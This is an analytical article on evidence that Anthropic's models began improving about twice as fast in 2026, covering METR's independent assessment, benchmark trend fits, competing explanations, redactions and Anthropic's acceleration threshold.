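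For human discoveries, an analyst has to reconstruct who did what. When Anthropic's own index began rising faster with Mythos Preview, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the main advances and concluded that AI had not helped significantly. It considered the advances too sensitive to describe publicly but gave external reviewers some additional detail. Staff had also claimed early on that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. These contributions turned out to be real but smaller than claimed or different in kind, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic followed up only positive claims, so it could catch staff overstating AI's role but not overlooking it.

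The timing can also be misleading, because the models that helped to build Mythos Preview were older and less capable. Anthropic argues that even if AI had caused the bend, that would be little evidence of how much Mythos Preview itself contributes. Redwood Research thinks this reasoning is backwards, because if weaker models had already caused a large speed-up, a stronger one should cause an even larger one.

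Even with complete data, there may be no single figure for AI's share of an acceleration, because the causes multiply each other's effects. Suppose AI alone would make progress 1.5 times as fast, extra compute alone would do the same, and together they make it 2.25 times as fast. Without AI, the pace would fall from 2.25 to 1.5, so AI appears to account for 0.75 of the 1.25 increase, or 60%. The same calculation also gives 60% for compute. On a logarithmic scale, each accounts for half. A claim that AI caused "most" of an acceleration is therefore hard to interpret unless it comes with an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI.

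## The speed-up reported in 2026

The 2024 speed-up appeared in public scores for the whole AI frontier, but the one reported in 2026 concerns a single company, Anthropic, and much of the evidence comes from models it has not released. Anthropic first measured a steeper trend in April. In November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025.

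### A steeper line in April

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its models' scores on AECI, its own version of the Epoch index. It tried three dates for the bend between the lines, and the later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on the date. Mythos Preview had a large influence on the later slope because few models came after the bend.

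Mythos Preview's one-off lead of about five months could by itself produce ratios across this range, depending on how long before Mythos Preview the later line starts.

Anthropic also ran an ablation check and a walk-forward check. An ablation check repeats the fit without part of the data to see whether the bend depends on that part. A walk-forward check repeats the fit as of successive dates, each time without the later data. Both can expose a fragile result, but telling a jump from a lasting change requires later models. Anthropic attributed the bend to human research rather than to AI.

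### Later measurements

Anthropic repeated the measurement as it trained more models. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, reported a speed-up of 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. The card for Haiku 5.5 reported about 1.7, and METR's November estimate was 1.9. METR attributed the last increase to including newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

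These estimates share most of their data, so they don't independently confirm a speed-up. But the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is some evidence that Mythos Preview was not a one-off jump. If it had been, later models would have returned to the old rate of progress, and adding them should have lowered the ratio.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

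Anthropic gave METR much of the information that outsiders usually lack. Besides benchmark scores, METR saw historical data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and which employees had contributed to which advances. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share. The benchmark scores covered three unreleased models, which The Indian Express lists as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

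METR estimates the slope ratio at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it judges that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised by a true ratio of 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. That range runs from about 13 months of progress in a year at the earlier pace, which would hardly count as an acceleration, to almost three years' worth.

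If METR chose October 2025 because the trend in the scores changes there, even the formal interval is probably too narrow, as with any break date found by searching the data.

The ratio also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's figures may understate its earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case mixing the companies' scores could distort the trend.

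METR names further sources of error in both directions. AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. But the average since October 2025 may understate the current rate if automation is still speeding up research.

According to thezvi, before METR's results came out, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. METR's 95% interval excludes Greenblatt's range, but its estimates under other analysis choices do not. The result is therefore surprising given those forecasts, but it does not rule them out.

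### A jump and a steeper slope

Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, halfway through the year that METR compared with the earlier period. A jump in the middle of a period raises the later scores relative to the earlier ones, which makes the fitted slope much steeper. Suppose Anthropic's models appeared at regular intervals and the rate of progress never changed, except for one jump equal to 5.1 months of progress. A line fitted to the 12 months would still be 1.6 times as steep as the old one. That ratio is inside METR's interval, so the interval alone doesn't rule out a single jump.

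The unreleased models are a better test because they came later. METR and thezvi both conclude from the internal scores that a jump alone is not enough.

A jump combined with a smaller change of slope may fit the data as well as METR's description does. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways, such as with only the public models or only the largest family at each date. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well. dprkay had expected something like this because Anthropic could use Mythos internally to speed up later research.

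The two descriptions lead to different forecasts. dprkay reads METR's recent trend as 29 points a year. If the slope before Mythos was 13.6 points a year, as Anthropic had fitted up to Claude Opus 4.6, then 1.63 times that is about 22 points a year. Starting from the same score, the forecasts would be 3 to 4 points apart after six months and 7 after a year. With errors of 1 to 2 points in each score, Anthropic could probably tell them apart within a year if its benchmarks were still hard enough.

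### A delayed version of the 2024 speed-up

Another explanation is that Anthropic caught up with a change that had already happened elsewhere. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's thread still active in November 2026, argues in a comment on METR's findings that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's. OpenAI's models improved so quickly that they set most of the records, and the frontier's trend became almost the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up in 2024, and the slope of their trend roughly doubled only in late 2025.

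Each company's pace of progress thus doubled once, at a different time, and the frontier's pace did not quadruple. nostalgebraist asks why the second doubling should have a different cause from the first. In 2024, AI agents were too weak for anyone to credit them with the speed-up, and the usual explanation was reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic might have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later.

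This explanation needs no new cause, and it accounts for the similar size of the two changes. One difficulty is that Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the trend steepened. The delay would have to come from the scale or quality of the training rather than the basic technique. Another difficulty is that METR had historical data on Anthropic's progress in reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

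Future scores could help decide between the explanations. If Anthropic made a one-time change in its training methods, as nostalgebraist suggests, the steeper line should stay roughly straight, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI help is the main cause and grows with each model, the line should keep getting steeper. A straight line would not rule out AI help as the main cause, though, because diminishing returns could offset its growth.

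### Why the public index stayed on trend

The public Epoch index shows no comparable break in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was only 1.7 points above the trend in September, and the frontier had advanced since GPT-5 at close to its post-2024 rate. The index and METR's study can both be correct because they measure different things.

The frontier contains only the best models, so a company can speed up for months without affecting it. In the following invented example, the leading company gains 15 points a year. A rival starts 7 points behind but has just begun to gain 29 points a year.

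| Month | Leader | Rival | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150.0 | 143.0 | 150.0 |
| 3 | 153.8 | 150.3 | 153.8 |
| 6 | 157.5 | 157.5 | 157.5 |
| 9 | 161.3 | 164.8 | 164.8 |
| 12 | 165.0 | 172.0 | 172.0 |

The frontier's slope stays the same for the first six months and doubles only when the rival takes the lead. An analyst who compared the start and end of the series after a year would find a gain of 22 points, or a slope ratio of about 1.5, even though the rival had been improving at nearly twice the leader's rate throughout.

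In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the top score on 9 June 2026 by less than a point. If Anthropic's faster trend reached the frontier at about that time, it had less than three months to affect the public record before Epoch AI fitted its September trend. Even a doubling in speed would not stand out in that time, so the September index is weak evidence against METR's finding.

The public index also omits Models 2, 3 and 4. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, argues that the acceleration is visible only if analysts count such models. nostalgebraist disagrees and sees Anthropic's late-2025 break in the ordinary Epoch index. They may be describing different features of the same data. Public scores show a rise around Mythos, but without the later internal models it is harder to tell whether the faster pace continued.

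The benchmarks also differ. AECI includes tests that Anthropic has not published, and its models might have improved more on those than on the public ones. An independent group could test this by running several generations of Anthropic's models on both sets of benchmarks and comparing the slope ratios.

### How much METR attributes to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and calls this figure highly uncertain. It attributes less of the early acceleration to AI and says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

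An 80% share of the increase from 1 to 1.9 would be 0.72, leaving 0.18 for other causes. Without AI's share, progress would be 1.18 times as fast as before October 2025. AI would then make progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is less than a doubling. Dividing the increase on a logarithmic scale would give a figure slightly higher than 1.6.

METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, which rules out one of the strongest rival explanations. But this finding does not cover the compute that researchers use for experiments. If Anthropic greatly expanded that compute, its staff could have found better methods faster even with the same tools.

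Human discoveries, extra staff or better data could also have started the speed-up. Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that such causes may have started it but cannot explain why it lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) The 2024 speed-up weakens this argument, because a new training method seems to have started that one too, and the faster pace continued for well over a year without anyone attributing it to AI systems doing research.

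The main public evidence for AI's role comes from interviews and surveys. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and does little research on its own, though METR saw signs that independent work would soon matter more. In informal polls in October, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for the company.

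Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, how much AI speeds up progress would remain uncertain. In the simple uplift model, progress would be 1.6 times as fast with the exponent of 0.19 that Anthropic's estimates imply, or 2.7 times as fast with an exponent of 0.4.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, starting from a doubling of overall progress and asking how much AI must be helping researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

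1. Training compute has not sped up, so algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She assumes a factor of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.
2. If labour and experimental compute contribute equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9.
3. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner. Maintaining the new pace for several months therefore takes still more help, perhaps a factor of 10.

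A factor of 10 is close to the 12-fold gain that employees reported, which Cotra finds surprising. But the agreement offers only limited support for her conclusion, because she considers substantially higher or lower values plausible and the calculation assumes that AI is responsible for roughly a doubling.

METR found no clear evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

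### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. METR says in the published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material.

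Despite the redactions, readers can roughly check the change in slope against the published AECI chart. They have much less evidence about its cause, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Outsiders therefore have more reason to accept that Anthropic sped up than to accept the figure of 80%.

Even with full access, METR did not reach a clear answer. It says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure about it. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. The redactions prevent outside experts from judging which interpretation is best.

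Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding technical methods. It applies less clearly to other information that could help outsiders evaluate the attribution, such as a summary of how much each cause contributed.

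### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration at about twice the earlier pace. The public version of its August 2026 Risk Report put the speed-up from AI below that threshold, but the private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. Yet Anthropic considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2.

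Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The detector that narrowly missed the 2024 speed-up created the same problem.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic intends the threshold as an early warning, so models can cross it while the immediate danger is still low.

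Anthropic's position had shifted by early November. In the registration document for its planned stock-market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's findings and the policy's wording that Anthropic has already crossed it.

Part of the disagreement depends on which of the policy's two reference rates an analyst uses. Against the fastest extended rate before AI contributed much, METR's estimate of 1.9 is too close to 2 to settle whether the pace doubled. The other reference is the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect. If that means progress without AI's contribution, then AI's 80% share of a 1.9-fold speed-up increased the pace only 1.6-fold. The overall ratio would have to reach about 2.7 before AI's share alone doubled the pace.

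However, the policy also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects, so the company could meet that condition while its measured ratio is still below 2. The outcome also does not depend on the exact 80% figure, because automation only has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling.

McCandlish did not say whether he thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. Rodriguez explains that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

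### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI's November figures come from work that its researchers gave to AI agents, not from benchmarks. Estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and success on tasks of four to eight hours rose by a similar number of percentage points. But two dates give only one rate of improvement, so these figures cannot show whether that rate changed.

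Naam argues that OpenAI's agents have fallen far behind the benchmark trend, because their 80% time horizon grew so slowly between June and October. His conclusion depends partly on the success rate he chose. A curve of the kind METR uses can be fitted through OpenAI's two task lengths in each month, if the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale stands for all its tasks:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth | Doubling time |
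|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times | 19 months |

The same data show rapid growth at 50% and very little at 80%. Performance improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve, so its 80% point hardly moved. The 80% figures are much less certain because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those used to fit it. However, the October value matches Naam's own estimate of 16 minutes for OpenAI.

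The mix of tasks may also have changed. As agents improve, researchers are likely to give them harder or vaguer tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. Researchers might also learn to avoid tasks that agents fail, which would make progress look faster.

METR limits its claim about Anthropic to well-specified tasks, so the claim could be right even if agents improve more slowly on messy work. Naam credits METR with recognising the gap between the two kinds of task and trying to make its benchmarks more realistic. His critique also uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which he says has not released information as detailed as OpenAI's. The critique is therefore stronger evidence against extrapolating benchmark trends to all research than against METR's estimate for Anthropic.

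Agents can speed up a laboratory without reliably completing long research tasks. If an agent fails at an eight-hour project but can do many of its parts, a researcher who divides up the project and checks the results may finish much sooner. Anthropic's staff mostly described this kind of help. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is compatible with large gains of this kind, provided people can check the work quickly.

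The gap matters more for forecasts of full automation. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will be nearly fully automated by the end of that year. This forecast assumes that AI will keep taking over research at the recent pace even as the remaining work becomes harder to specify and check. OpenAI's data give some reason to doubt this, because when a model succeeds on half of its tasks, people still have to find and repair the other half.
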